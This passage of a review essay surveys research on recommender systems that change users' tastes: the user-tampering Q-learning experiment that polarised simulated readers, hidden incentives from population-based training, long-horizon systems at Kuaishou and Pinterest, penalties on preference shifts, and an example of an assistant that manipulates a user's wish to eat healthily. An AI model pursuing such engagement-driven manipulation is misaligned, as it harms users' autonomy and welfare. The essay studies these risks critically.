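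But entropy here measures how viewing is spread across items, regardless of their subject. With a catalogue of 10,000 clips, menus of five and λ = 0.05, the 2022 result shows that the recommender can keep a user's viewing spread evenly over any 500 clips. The menu-time test shows that it can do the same with any 81, and all 81 could be about gambling. Having a choice limits how often the user watches any one clip, but it does little to limit how much she watches about one subject if the recommender can fill whole menus with it.

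### When memory fades

In the 2022 model the user never forgets, so the mix of picks in a long memory changes slowly. Suppose the user whose scores finish reversing when gambling fills half her memory has made 1,000 picks, none of them gambling. If gambling is then on every menu, it takes about 6,400 more picks on average to fill half her memory. In the 2024 model, each new pick multiplies the weight of all earlier ones by γ, so her memory reaches back about 1/(1 − γ) picks. With γ = 0.99, it reaches back about 100 picks, and the same change takes about 200.

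Forgetting makes it harder to keep up with the reachable set, because the recommender's estimates of her scores go out of date sooner. If her memory horizon grows as Tᶜ, the 2024 bound on learning regret grows as T^(1−c/4), which is T^(3/4) for c = 1 and T^(7/8) for c = 1/2.

But because the user forgets, the recommender can also replace her memory and so aim for patterns outside the reachable set. Agarwal and Brown prove this for users who generally like what they know, meaning that each item's score stays within a factor σ of (1 − λ)vᵢ + λ. At almost any memory, the recommender can then produce patterns slightly different from the one she remembers, and so move her across the catalogue in small steps. It can match nearly any pattern that includes a fraction φ = 4kλσ² of viewing spread evenly across the catalogue. With five-item menus, λ = 0.001 and σ = 1, φ is 0.02, so a recommender could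 get her to pick a single item about 98% of the time. A low λ shrinks the reachable set, but it helps the recommender here because a user who rarely tries anything unfamiliar is easy to keep once she has moved. For the user with λ = 0.3 and two-item menus, φ would exceed 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

The best rate in this case is again T^(3/4), at c = 1/2. The guarantee fails if her memory is as long as the whole run, because the recommender can't replace its contents quickly enough when rewards change. If her memory covers only a fixed number of picks, a simple method works for a similar class of users, as long as rewards change rarely. The recommender keeps its target on every menu and fills the other places with the items she remembers least. Because those items are always unfamiliar, her picks shift toward the target.

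Brown, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2024), in *Online Stackelberg Optimization via Nonlinear Control*, generalise the idea of moving in small steps. If the recommender knows how the user responds and can move her from any state to every nearby state in one round, it can keep its learning regret against the best fixed state to the order of √T over T rounds. They also prove that if there is a state near which no action can hold her still, then for some losses, every algorithm's learning regret grows linearly with T.

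### Hardness beyond the reachable set

A viewing pattern sustains itself if the recommender can keep producing it once the user's memory matches it, like the 77% in the example. Agarwal and Brown prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can find even a close approximation to the best such pattern for every preference model, unless every problem in the class NP has an efficient randomised algorithm. This holds even when the recommender has a complete description of the user's preference model and only one item earns a reward, at a fixed rate.

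Agarwal and Brown's proof builds the user's tastes around a known hard problem, finding the largest group of points in a network with no two of them linked. The paying item's score is high only if the other items she remembers include no linked pair, and it rises with the number of those items. These tastes are a worst case. In the proof as written, the score can jump when an item's share of memory crosses 1/n, whereas most of their algorithms assume smooth preferences. Steering the user to 77% gambling only required putting gambling on every menu, which takes no difficult computation.

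For some users with very short memories, even the reachable set is too demanding a benchmark. Agarwal and Brown construct users for whom each sequence of recent picks has its own randomly chosen set of items that the menu must show alongside the rewarded item. If the menu shows the wrong ones, the user picks the rewarded item at most three quarters as often. There are about n^(log n) such sequences, so new ones keep coming up, and the recommender's regret grows linearly for about that many rounds. Short memory may not be the only cause, since these users' λ is also far below the minimum of k/n that the positive theorem requires.

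### Whose losses count

These theorems all measure the recommender's losses. As Uğurel and Yabe point out, few studies examine what the user lost by following a recommendation. Suppose the recommender gets a reward of 1 for each gambling clip and 0 for any other clip. The best pattern in the reachable set yields 0.23 per round, so a recommender that steers the user to watch gambling clips 77% of the time gets 0.77 and has negative learning regret. If a gambling clip is worth 0.2 to her under her initial preferences and any other clip is worth 0.8, her own loss rises from 0.14 to 0.46 per clip.

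The impossibility results don't protect her either. Agarwal and Brown prove that when rewards may change arbitrarily, no algorithm can always match the best of the patterns that may send users down "rabbit holes". They conclude that a platform can't hope to optimise over such patterns, but a platform that earns steadily from one subject doesn't need to match the best pattern in every case.

The user in these models also picks something from every menu for all T rounds, however poor the menus are, so the recommender never risks losing her. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, let her reject the menu and choose from everything that exists, including harmful items that the recommender never shows. If she rejects 20% of menus, and harmful items make up 5% of the total score of everything available, she chooses a harmful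 item 0.2 × 0.05 = 1% of the time.

If a user's tastes are fixed, showing her the k items she likes best both maximises clicks and minimises harm, because each accepted recommendation replaces a choice made elsewhere. This no longer holds if each choice pulls her tastes toward the item she picked, because harmless recommendations can then move her tastes closer to harmful content off the platform. In simulations based on film ratings, policies that accounted for this drift achieved a better combination of clicks and harm than the baselines. However, the researchers used IMDb's parental guidelines to decide which films were harmful, rather than whether viewers regretted watching them.

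## Recommenders that learn to change their users

In Dean and Morgenstern's model, a platform shifts a user's tastes as a side effect of showing her things she likes. A recommender can also learn to give up clicks now to change her tastes and get more clicks later. If changing her tastes raises long-run engagement, training the recommender to maximise that engagement may be enough to produce this behaviour, even if nobody asks for it.

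The standard method for such training is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. At each step it observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. Over many trials it adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to increase the total

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

For a recommender, the state might be a record of what the user has seen and clicked, the action might be the choice of the next item, and the reward might be a click. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A recommender with γ at 0 is myopic and maximises only the response to the next item, while one with γ close to 1 is far-sighted and also gives weight to later responses.

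Suppose a left-wing reader clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones, and every right-wing article she sees hardens her views, multiplying her probability of clicking on left-wing articles by 1.055. Showing her one right-wing article instead of a left-wing one loses the recommender 0.3 of a click on average. It also adds 0.022 to her click probability on every later left-wing article, so the recommender makes up the loss after 14 of them. Over 30 articles, showing her only left-wing ones brings in 12 clicks on average, while showing 11 right-wing articles followed by 19 left-wing ones brings in about 14.8. A myopic recommender would not do this, because the first step loses clicks. If the articles never ran out, showing right-wing articles first would increase total discounted clicks only if the discount factor γ were above about 0.93.

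### User tampering

Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call this strategy user tampering and analyse it with a causal influence diagram, which shows the system's decisions, the facts about the world and the rewards, with arrows for what affects what. The obvious diagram for a recommender has only three parts, which are the recommendation A, the recorded state S (the user's recent clicks) and the reward R. A changes S, and the change in S determines R.

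Evans and Kasirzadeh show with an example that something is missing. Alice and Bob are students who have both clicked on the same three articles about politics at their university. Alice cares about politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. Their records are identical, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs another variable, θ, for the user's own preferences, opinions and interests. Since what people read also affects their interests, it needs an arrow from each recommendation to the user's later θ. Together these arrows create the path

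Aₜ → θₜ₊₁ → Sₜ₊₂ → Rₜ₊₁

An article changes the reader, who then responds differently to the next one. Her response is recorded and produces the reward. Evans and Kasirzadeh call user tampering "learnable" if some change in θ would raise the expected total reward. A trained recommender "exploits" user tampering if its policy differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations left users unchanged. This definition doesn't require the system to have a concept of manipulation, or even an explicit model of the user.

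They conclude that a media recommender built entirely with reinforcement learning is either unsafe or almost certainly unviable commercially. To plan ahead, it must keep track of how the user responded to earlier items, and those responses depend on θ. A designer could remove the incentive by making the reward independent of engagement, which a commercial platform is unlikely to accept, or by giving up on planning ahead, which was the reason to use reinforcement learning. (Other researchers would keep both and penalise the system for shifting preferences.)

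The argument shows that recommenders can have an incentive to tamper with users, but "unsafe" is a strong word for this. A recommender can learn to tamper whenever its recommendations can change people in a way that raises later engagement, whether or not those people would mind. In one of the paper's examples, a recommender shows posts about a singer to users with no interest in her because some will become fans, and many of those fans would presumably be glad of the change.

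### An experiment with simulated readers

To see whether an algorithm would find such a strategy, Evans and Kasirzadeh simulated a recommender that shows a reader 30 political articles, one at a time. For each it chooses a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and it gets a reward of 1 for a click. It trains on five readers, who start with these click probabilities:

| Reader | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
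|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

When a left-wing reader sees a right-wing article, the simulation multiplies her probability of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor between 1.01 and 1.10, up to a maximum probability of 0.75. Right-wing readers react to left-wing articles in the same way. Nothing else changes a reader's click probabilities, and the centrist's stay fixed throughout.

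The recommender doesn't see these probabilities. Its state is just a count of how many articles it has shown from each source and how many of them the reader clicked. It learns by Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in state s and chooses well afterwards. After each step it moves that estimate toward

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

which is the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state s′. Over many runs, a high reward late in the sequence raises the estimated value of the earlier actions that led to it. The discount factor was 0.999, so a click on the last article counted for almost as much as one on the first.

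Evans and Kasirzadeh then tested the trained policy 10,000 times on each reader. With left-wing readers, it spent roughly the first quarter of the run trying out centrist and left-wing articles. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, although these readers seldom click on them, and in the second half it showed mostly left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing readers. It showed the centrist a mix that roughly matched her initial preferences. They found the same pattern when they retrained the system and when they tested it on four readers with new profiles. The second quarter is good evidence of tampering as they define it, since showing those articles would only lose clicks if it left the reader unchanged.

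But the simulation assumes the effect that lets tampering increase clicks. Evans and Kasirzadeh based this assumption on research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, which found that seeing opposing views on social media can increase polarisation, and they call their version a significant simplification. In the simulation the effect never wears off and no reader leaves in frustration. They also chose basic Q-learning over the deep-learning version that a large platform would need, because the basic version provably converges on the best policy. If polarising readers increases clicks and the algorithm reliably finds whatever increases clicks, the outcome isn't very surprising. The experiment does show that an algorithm can find the strategy, and aim it at the right readers, from click counts alone. It provides no evidence about how real readers respond.

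Evans and Kasirzadeh found that tampering got about as many clicks in total as a crude policy that picks sources at random for the first ten articles and then sticks with whichever has the best click rate. A rough calculation for the strong-left reader gives a little under 12 clicks for either policy, because working out who she is uses up articles that could have gone toward polarising or pleasing her. They find this worrying, since training kept arriving at the polarising policy when a much less manipulative one was nearly as good. On the other hand, a platform in this position could rule out tampering and lose few clicks.

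The readers' regret is also smaller than one might expect. If an article's initial click probability measures its value to the reader, the strong-left reader loses 0.3 on each right-wing article, but the left-wing articles in the second half are what she would have chosen at the start. If the run continued, her average loss would shrink toward zero, so she would have no persistent regret by her initial preferences. She might object on reflection to having become more partisan, but click probabilities don't measure that.

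### Changing the training and not the goal

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found that it is harder than it looks to make a recommender myopic, which might prevent all this. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs. A system that predicts clicks can become more accurate by learning to predict users better, but also by changing their interests or driving away the users it predicts badly. They call the incentive to change its inputs in these last two ways "hidden" if the system would not learn to act on it even with unlimited capacity and training. Changing the training procedure can reveal a hidden incentive even if the objective stays the same.

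The change they studied most was population-based training, a common way of tuning machine learning systems. It trains many learners side by side, each in its own copy of the environment. At regular intervals it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly varies the copies' settings, such as the learning rate. Even if each learner optimises only its immediate reward, the selection step compares learners after their earlier actions have had time to take effect, so it can favour one whose past behaviour made its present task easier.

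Krueger and colleagues built two small tests for this. In the first, a system predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best guess is zero for each. But if it guesses above 0.5 for one, the other becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. That guess adds at least 0.25 to its expected squared error in the current round but reduces its error in the next.

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

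| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting gains the agent half a point immediately each time, but an agent that always defects gets −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. With a discount factor of zero, the agent should defect, so Krueger and colleagues count mostly cooperating as a failure.

Ordinary training almost always passed both tests. Population-based training often failed them when the population was large, and more frequent selection made failure more likely. In the dilemma, a learner scores well the first time it defects, but one that keeps defecting scores worse than one that keeps cooperating, so selection tends to preserve cooperation.

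Even Q-learning with a discount factor of zero and no selection step cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. When an agent that seldom changes its behaviour cooperates, it has usually cooperated in the previous round too, so it learns to associate cooperation with a reward that the previous move earned. This required a contrived starting point, without which the agent always learned to defect.

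They then simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. In the simulation, reading about a topic always increases a reader's interest in it, and readers return more often if the top article interests them. The recommender learns only to predict the next click. With population-based training, it became accurate sooner than with ordinary training, and readers' interests changed faster and further. Once accuracy exceeded 60%, readers' interests also changed more than they did under ordinary training at the same accuracy. As in the experiment with political articles, the designers built in the drift, but here a different training procedure increased it.

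Their remedy, "context swapping", keeps moving learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefits the next. It reduced failures in the two tests to nearly normal levels in most cases. It didn't help on the news site, where the copies had diverged and needed different recommendations.

An ordinary product test resembles population-based training in that each version is scored on users it has had time to influence. A company gives two groups of users different versions of a feed, waits several weeks, and keeps the version with higher engagement. Repeated tests could favour versions that change people in profitable ways, even if every version is myopic. How strongly they do so is unknown, and with engagement gains of a fraction of a percent, much of the selection may be for other traits.

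### How far-sighted real recommenders are

A strong objection is that real systems are mostly myopic and that the others learn too slowly to discover anything so elaborate. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, a paper from the Russian company VK, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) note that developers typically train the models that pick out candidate items to predict the next interaction. Even some systems that use reinforcement learning, such as OneRec, are trained to match the platform's existing ranking model, not to optimise long-term reward. Matveev and colleagues trained a far-sighted music recommender, with a discount factor of 0.9, but tested it only on recorded data. Feedback on real platforms is sparse and delayed, and real users, unlike simulated ones, can't be reset for another trial.

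Several large platforms nevertheless already optimise for the long run, and Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has done so for years. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a system there that learns to minimise the time until users next open the app. Its discount factor is 0.95 per session, which gives it a horizon of roughly 20 sessions. In a live test against an older tuning method, users opened the app 0.45% more often after 100 days. The gain grew slowly for 80 days and then sharply, which suggests that a platform can benefit even when its system learns slowly.

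However, this system has limited means of carrying out a plan like the one in the political simulation, which depends on showing particular content at particular stages. It sets eight weights, which determine how much predicted watch time, likes, follows and other responses count in the ranking, and its detailed record of the user's behaviour covers only her last three requests for videos. It could still learn that favouring follows brings people back.

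A newer Kuaishou system, which chooses the page a user lands on when she opens the app, explicitly weighs immediate use against later use. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Bootstrapping to Sequence Modeling* that sending her to the page of accounts she follows may gain nothing in the morning but make her more likely to return in the evening. The system forecasts how long she will use the app that day and chooses pages to reach that total. In a 42-day test, it raised time in the app by 0.37% compared with the Q-learning system it replaced, and it now serves all of Kuaishou's users. But it chooses among only three pages and starts over each day, so it doesn't account for a change in taste that would increase her use next month.

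Kuaishou has also trained a system to deepen users' attachment to particular creators. In *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) reward the system when a viewer clicks on a creator's content, watches it, follows the creator or sends a paid gift, counting these events over the whole relationship. In a test with over 20 million treated users on the live-streaming feed of Kwai, Kuaishou's international app, revenue rose by 39% (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%). In an offline simulation, the system got clicks on 50% of items, compared with 59% for a conventional ranking model, but its sessions were about six times as long. Developers thus already train recommenders to give up immediate clicks for later engagement.

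### Pinterest's downstream rewards

Pinterest, where people browse and save images called Pins, gets some of the same benefits without full reinforcement learning. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) first looked for behaviour that predicts when an occasional user will become a regular one. Saving Pins and exploring related Pins in depth were among the best predictors. People who skimmed many topics were less likely to become regulars, after adjusting for how much they had seen.

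They then trained the ranking model to predict both the immediate response to a recommendation and what follows it. One "downstream reward" adds up later saves, downloads and screenshots until the session ends, discounting each further step, as in reinforcement learning with a short horizon. The model learns this sum from past sessions by ordinary prediction, and Pinterest ranks Pins by a weighted sum of the immediate and downstream predictions. A separate tuning process chooses the weights to improve measures related to retention while holding immediate engagement steady. A long-run goal can therefore influence the feed even though each component only makes predictions.

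In three- to four-week tests on the home feed, rewarding the recommender for later downloads and screenshots increased successful sessions (those with at least one action, such as a save or a search) by 0.36%. Pinterest has since deployed downstream rewards in its home feed, related Pins, search and notifications. Some commercial recommenders therefore optimize for more than the next click, although most of these systems optimize for outcomes within a session, a day or a few weeks.

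The tests of these recommenders measured engagement, so they don't show whether any of them changes tastes. Pinterest comes closest, with a reward for drawing people into new interests. Wang and colleagues doubled the training weight of Pins that a user had engaged with and that were unlike any of her known interests. The share of weekly users with two or more kinds of interest rose by 0.18%. But an interest counts as new if it is new to Pinterest's records, so a woman who has built furniture for years is counted as adopting an interest when she saves her first woodworking Pin.

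Some of the gains look more like better matching than changed preferences. Pinterest also penalises Pins that people open and abandon within a second, or half a second for less active users. Time spent rose by 0.35%, and people hid and reported fewer Pins, as one would expect if the feed had simply stopped showing them things they didn't want. The growing gains in Kuaishou's 100-day test could come from an algorithm that was still learning, from users who were changing, or both. Averages this small could also reflect either a slight effect on everyone or a large effect on a few people.

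A company could learn more by giving both groups the same feed after the test. If the difference between the groups lasted, the recommender would have changed something in the treated users, though not necessarily their tastes. Kuaishou and Pinterest measured their reported gains while the groups' feeds still differed.

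## Measuring and limiting the changes a recommender causes

Testing a recommender on live users shows how it affects them only after it has done so. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to check before deployment. The method learns from old interaction logs how users' preferences change, and predicts how they would change under a new recommender. It then compares the predicted changes with ones that seem harmless and penalises the difference during training. Ordinary engagement metrics don't penalise preference changes, so a system that completely overwrote a user's preferences would still score well as long as she stayed engaged.

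### Predicting how users would change

As in Dean and Morgenstern's model, the user's preferences are a vector u, each item is a vector x, and the item's value to her is the inner product u·x. The recommender shows a set of items, called a slate, and she picks one. The logs hold slates and picks but no preferences, so the method needs an assumption about how preferences lead to picks. Carroll and colleagues assume that the probability of picking an item is proportional to

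(the item's share of the slate) × e^(β u·x)

where β measures how decisive she is. If half the slate is cooking worth 0.8 to her and half is gambling worth 0.2, she picks cooking 65% of the time when β is 1 and 92% of the time when β is 4.

A transformer, the type of neural network used in chatbots, estimates the user's preferences at the next step from her slates and picks so far. The formula turns that estimate into a predicted pick from the next slate, and training adjusts the network until its predictions match the logged picks. The training data include neither her preferences nor a rule for how they change, but the network predicts better if it learns such a rule.

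The method forecasts a new recommender's effect on a user by letting it choose a slate, drawing a simulated pick, adding both to the user's history and repeating. Averaging many such runs gives a range of preferences she might end up with. A second version estimates from her later picks what she was like at the start, then simulates what she would have become under a different recommender. This matters because older recommenders have already influenced the users in the logs, and a forecast that began today would treat any damage from those recommenders as part of her starting point.

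The method depends heavily on its assumption about picks, since quite different preferences can produce the same picks. In the paper's tests, a moderately wrong β did little harm, while larger errors did more. Wrong versions of the assumption also predicted picks less accurately, so a platform could notice the problem. A more serious limitation is that the method counts anything that alters a pick as a preference, so a corrected belief, a new habit or a better-trained ear would all show up as a shift in u.

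### Safe shifts and the penalty

Carroll and colleagues don't try to define a bad change. They list a few "safe shifts", meaning changes they trust not to be especially harmful, and treat distance from these as a warning sign. The simplest is no change at all from the user's initial preferences. Another is the "natural" shift, which they define as how her preferences would have moved if the feed had chosen at random. The distance adds up, over the items she picks, how much more each is worth to her now than it would be under the safe preferences:

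D = Σ (xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ)

Take the user whose feed raised the value she places on gambling clips from 0.2 to 0.8 and lowered the value she places on cooking clips from 0.8 to 0.2. Suppose a random feed would have left her at 0.4 for gambling and 0.6 for cooking. Each gambling clip she picks then adds 0.6 to her distance from her initial preferences and 0.4 to her distance from her natural ones.

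During training, the recommender maximises engagement minus a weighted sum of the two distances. With the weights used in the paper, this is equivalent to scoring each item by the average of its current, initial and natural values. A gambling clip gets (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.4)/3, or about 0.47, and a cooking video gets (0.2 + 0.8 + 0.6)/3, or about 0.53. The penalised recommender therefore scores cooking slightly higher, while an unpenalised one would keep recommending gambling.

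### A test on simulated users

Researchers can't directly observe real people's preferences to check such estimates, so Carroll and colleagues simulated users. The simulation represents preferences and items as directions on a circle, and users start at around 130 degrees. At each step, users' preferences drift toward ones that the content they expect to see would satisfy more easily. This rule is adapted from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. Users near 270 degrees are the most decisive, with β, the measure of decisiveness, at 4, compared with 1 near 80 degrees. Decisive users yield more engagement, so the researchers deliberately gave the recommender an incentive to move people toward 270 degrees.

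They trained myopic and far-sighted recommenders, with and without the penalty, and used all three sets of preferences to score the items that users picked. The figures are total scores, averaged over 1,000 simulated runs.

| Recommender | Current preferences (engagement) | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Far-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
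| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the far-sighted recommender moved users' preferences into one region far from where they started, and the items they chose had almost no value by their original tastes. The myopic recommender pushed them in the same direction, but less strongly. With the penalty, the far-sighted recommender kept users much closer to the safe shifts. It also had the highest sum, but that sum was its training objective, so the result shows that the training worked, not that users were better off.

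Engagement of 5.28 is 30% below 7.49, a loss the paper describes as slight. Platforms that announce gains of a fraction of a percent would be unlikely to agree. The loss is about 8% compared with the unpenalised myopic recommender, which is closer to what many platforms run. The penalised recommender's items also suited users' initial preferences better than their current ones (6.21 against 5.28), so it was partly serving users' past preferences.

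All these figures rely on the simulation's true rules, which a real platform wouldn't know. Carroll and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with a network trained on 7,500 logged histories of ten steps each. A far-sighted recommender trained using this network, with the penalty, reached a true sum of 15.52, close to the 16.05 in the table.

It was less reliable for measurement. For the unpenalised far-sighted recommender trained the same way, it estimated a sum of 7.17, but the true sum was 3.36. It estimated the value of that recommender's items under natural preferences as +1.48, but the true value was −1.83. It still ranked the penalised far-sighted recommenders above the unpenalised ones, so it could help a platform choose between candidates. But it understated the harm most for the most harmful recommender, probably because that recommender produced user histories unlike any in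 the logs. The logs were also unusually helpful because the recommenders that produced them chose slates largely at random, which commercial recommenders don't do.

### Changed compared with what?

To say that a recommender changed someone, we need some idea of how she would otherwise have turned out. Carroll and colleagues (2024) define influence as any difference between how a person's type develops under a system and how it would develop if the system did nothing. That baseline is hard to apply to a feed because, unlike a chatbot, a feed has to show something, and whatever it shows may change her.

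A random feed removes the recommender's selection but still reflects the mix of content in the catalogue. If nine in ten uploaded clips are about gambling, about nine in ten clips in a random feed will be too, and in Dean and Morgenstern's model a user's tastes would move toward whatever that mix reinforces most strongly. Even in the 2022 simulation, where the catalogue was perfectly even, users with a random feed drifted toward 80 degrees. Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare a recommender with a user who could see everything available and choose for herself, and they offer the random feed as a practical substitute. The substitute is loose, because someone who could see everything would be unlikely to choose from a random sample.

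Studies of real platforms more often use a feed in reverse chronological order as the baseline. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter against this baseline and found that engagement-based ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to an opposing group. But a chronological feed favours whoever posts most often, and it may include accounts that an earlier recommender suggested. Other researchers compare using a platform with not using it. The result then depends on what people do instead, which may be to open a different app.

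Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one helps to isolate the effect of ranking, while taking the platform away measures the effect of the whole service. Neither shows how a person would have developed if nobody had selected anything for her, and probably no one ever has developed that way, since editors, shopkeepers and friends made selections before feeds existed. A platform could reasonably test against several baselines and worry most about shifts that appear against all of them. Even knowing exactly how she would have developed without the recommender would not settle what is good for her, because people also slide into gambling without one.

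### Eight objectives and how they fail

In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues ask what a system should maximise if its designer knew exactly how people change. They try their eight objectives on small invented cases. In one, a system can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. At first, Bob gives it 10 points for leaving him alone and −100 for showing him conspiracy theories. Once converted, he gives it 100 points for showing more and −100 for stopping. In another case, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate it if he became one. In a third, a user responds strongly to clickbait at first and then becomes disillusioned with the feed.

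| Objective | Preferences that count | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those she has at each moment | Converts Bob if it runs for three steps or more |
| Final | Those she ends up with | Converts Bob even in one step |
| Initial | Those she started with | Pushes Derek into poetry; can lock in views she would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the system | Also pushes Derek into poetry; gives up on improving on her natural development |
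| Constrained real-time | Those at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | Those she has now, one step ahead | Serves clickbait |
| Privileged | One set that the designer declares correct | Someone must choose the set; Derek's case can recur |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every set she could come to have must rate the system at least as highly as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

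Under the real-time objective, the system converts Bob because three steps of conspiracy theories earn −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 points, while leaving him alone earns 30. With a two-step horizon it would leave him alone, because the totals would be 0 and 20. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person with two possible states who can't switch back. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, a long enough horizon always makes the change worthwhile. But short horizons favor clickbait, because its reward comes immediately and its harms come later. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

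Adding up the scores of Bob's earlier and later selves requires a common scale, and asking each self for scores doesn't provide one. If the earlier Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he could give the system a score far below −100, but the later Bob could then raise his own scores to match, and neither has any reason to stop.

The penalised recommender of 2022 in effect combines the real-time, initial and natural-shift objectives. This protects Bob, because each further conspiracy theory after he has converted scores 100 − 100 − 100 = −100, while leaving him alone from the start scores 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 per step. But the 2024 paper also describes Diana, who is tired, scrolling on the couch, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. If it does, she exercises, and is then glad of the nudge and wants more. Her numbers are identical to Bob's, so the same penalty would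 also stop the trainer from nudging her.

### People who want their tastes changed

Many people would side with the trainer, and some systems exist mainly to change people, such as the educational assistants and therapy chatbots mentioned in the 2024 paper. Someone might also ask a music feed to help her get into jazz, or a video feed to help her stop watching gambling clips. Penalizing every shift treats such a change as harm even if she asked for it.

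One remedy is to learn people's meta-preferences, meaning the preferences they want to have. These would distinguish Diana's case, since she may wish she were someone who exercises, from that of Bob, who has no wish to become a conspiracy theorist. In the 2024 framework, a person scores only what the system does, so her wishes about her own future tastes can count only indirectly. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting her also score changes from one set of preferences to another. A platform might ask people what they'd like to get into or give up, and then penalise only the shifts they haven't asked for.

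A system that can influence preferences may also be able to influence meta-preferences, which are people's preferences about what they prefer. Carroll and colleagues' paper opens with an example in which Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant, trained to maximise her future satisfaction, learns that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits. She ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it. Her taste in food may not have changed much, but she no longer wishes to resist it. If the assistant were rewarded for every change she endorsed, it would have an even stronger incentive to influence what she endorses. Asking which meta-preferences she would like to have would not solve the problem, because the assistant might influence those answers too.

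The economist David George, whose theory of welfare relies on such second-order preferences, answers that most changes affect only first-order ones. Even when both change, he argues, one can still judge a person's welfare as long as they don't change together. That may describe someone who develops a craving for cigarettes and wishes she hadn't. His answer is less reassuring for a feed that shows a user gambling clips along with a community of people who admire gambling, because the two kinds of preference could well change together.

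A designer could count only the meta-preferences that a user stated before the system began. The system couldn't corrupt those, although an earlier system might already have done so. But this rule could hold the user to ambitions she has sensibly dropped. The 2024 paper also discusses a test from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, under which a nudge is acceptable if the person approves of it both before and after. Alice's assistant fails this test because she would have been appalled at the start. The test is harder to game than asking only afterwards, but it also rules out changes that people can't approve of in advance because they don't yet know what they would be getting.

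### Tastes that take time to acquire

In *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, Knight summarises the model in his 2026 paper *Engagement-based curation and the evolution of taste*. In the model, a listener's enjoyment of a musical style rises with the first encounters, as she learns to appreciate it, and falls once she has heard too much of it. The engagement that a platform measures therefore does not separate how good the music is from how familiar she is with it.

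A short test can measure a listener's response accurately and still lead a platform to make the wrong choice for her. In an invented example, she gets a value of 0.6 from each play of a song in a familiar style. Songs in a new style give her 0.3 for the first ten plays and 0.9 after that. Over 15 plays the new style averages 0.5, so a platform that stopped testing there would drop it. The two styles average the same at 20 plays, and over 100 plays the new style gives her a total of 84, compared with 60 from the familiar one.

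Knight analyses two kinds of curator that make this mistake. One accounts for how familiarity works but plans over too short a period, like a company whose tests last weeks or months while tastes take years to form. The other assumes that engagement simply reflects quality and ignores how its own past choices made some styles familiar and others stale. Its predictions can still become extremely accurate, because its choices keep producing data that confirm them. Dolan (2026) reports in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* that this second curator eventually stops exploring. It can also end up alternating between a good item, which it repeats until the listener is sick of it, and a poor one, without ever learning that a break from the good item would restore her enjoyment of it.

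Less accurate predictions can therefore leave listeners better off in the long run. A curator that makes some mistakes takes breaks from overplayed music and plays unfamiliar music often enough for people to acquire a taste for it. Too much noise harms listeners, because the curator then loses its information about them. Knight checked the mathematics with 1,000 simulated runs but didn't test it on people, which would take years.

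His main example is hip-hop, which began at parties in the Bronx in the 1970s and took about two decades to become the top-selling genre in America. He suggests that an algorithm that controlled all music discovery would have stopped recommending it after a poor first test. That is plausible, but radio stations also played little hip-hop for years, and it grew because listeners could hear it elsewhere. The danger is therefore greatest where one recommender controls most of what people hear.

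*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* reports that in an experiment with 8.5 million Netflix users, a better recommender moved viewing from a few hits to a larger number of moderately popular titles. Greater accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily narrow what an audience watches as a whole. But the result doesn't show whether anyone acquired a new taste, because each viewer might have been getting lesser-known titles in styles she already liked.

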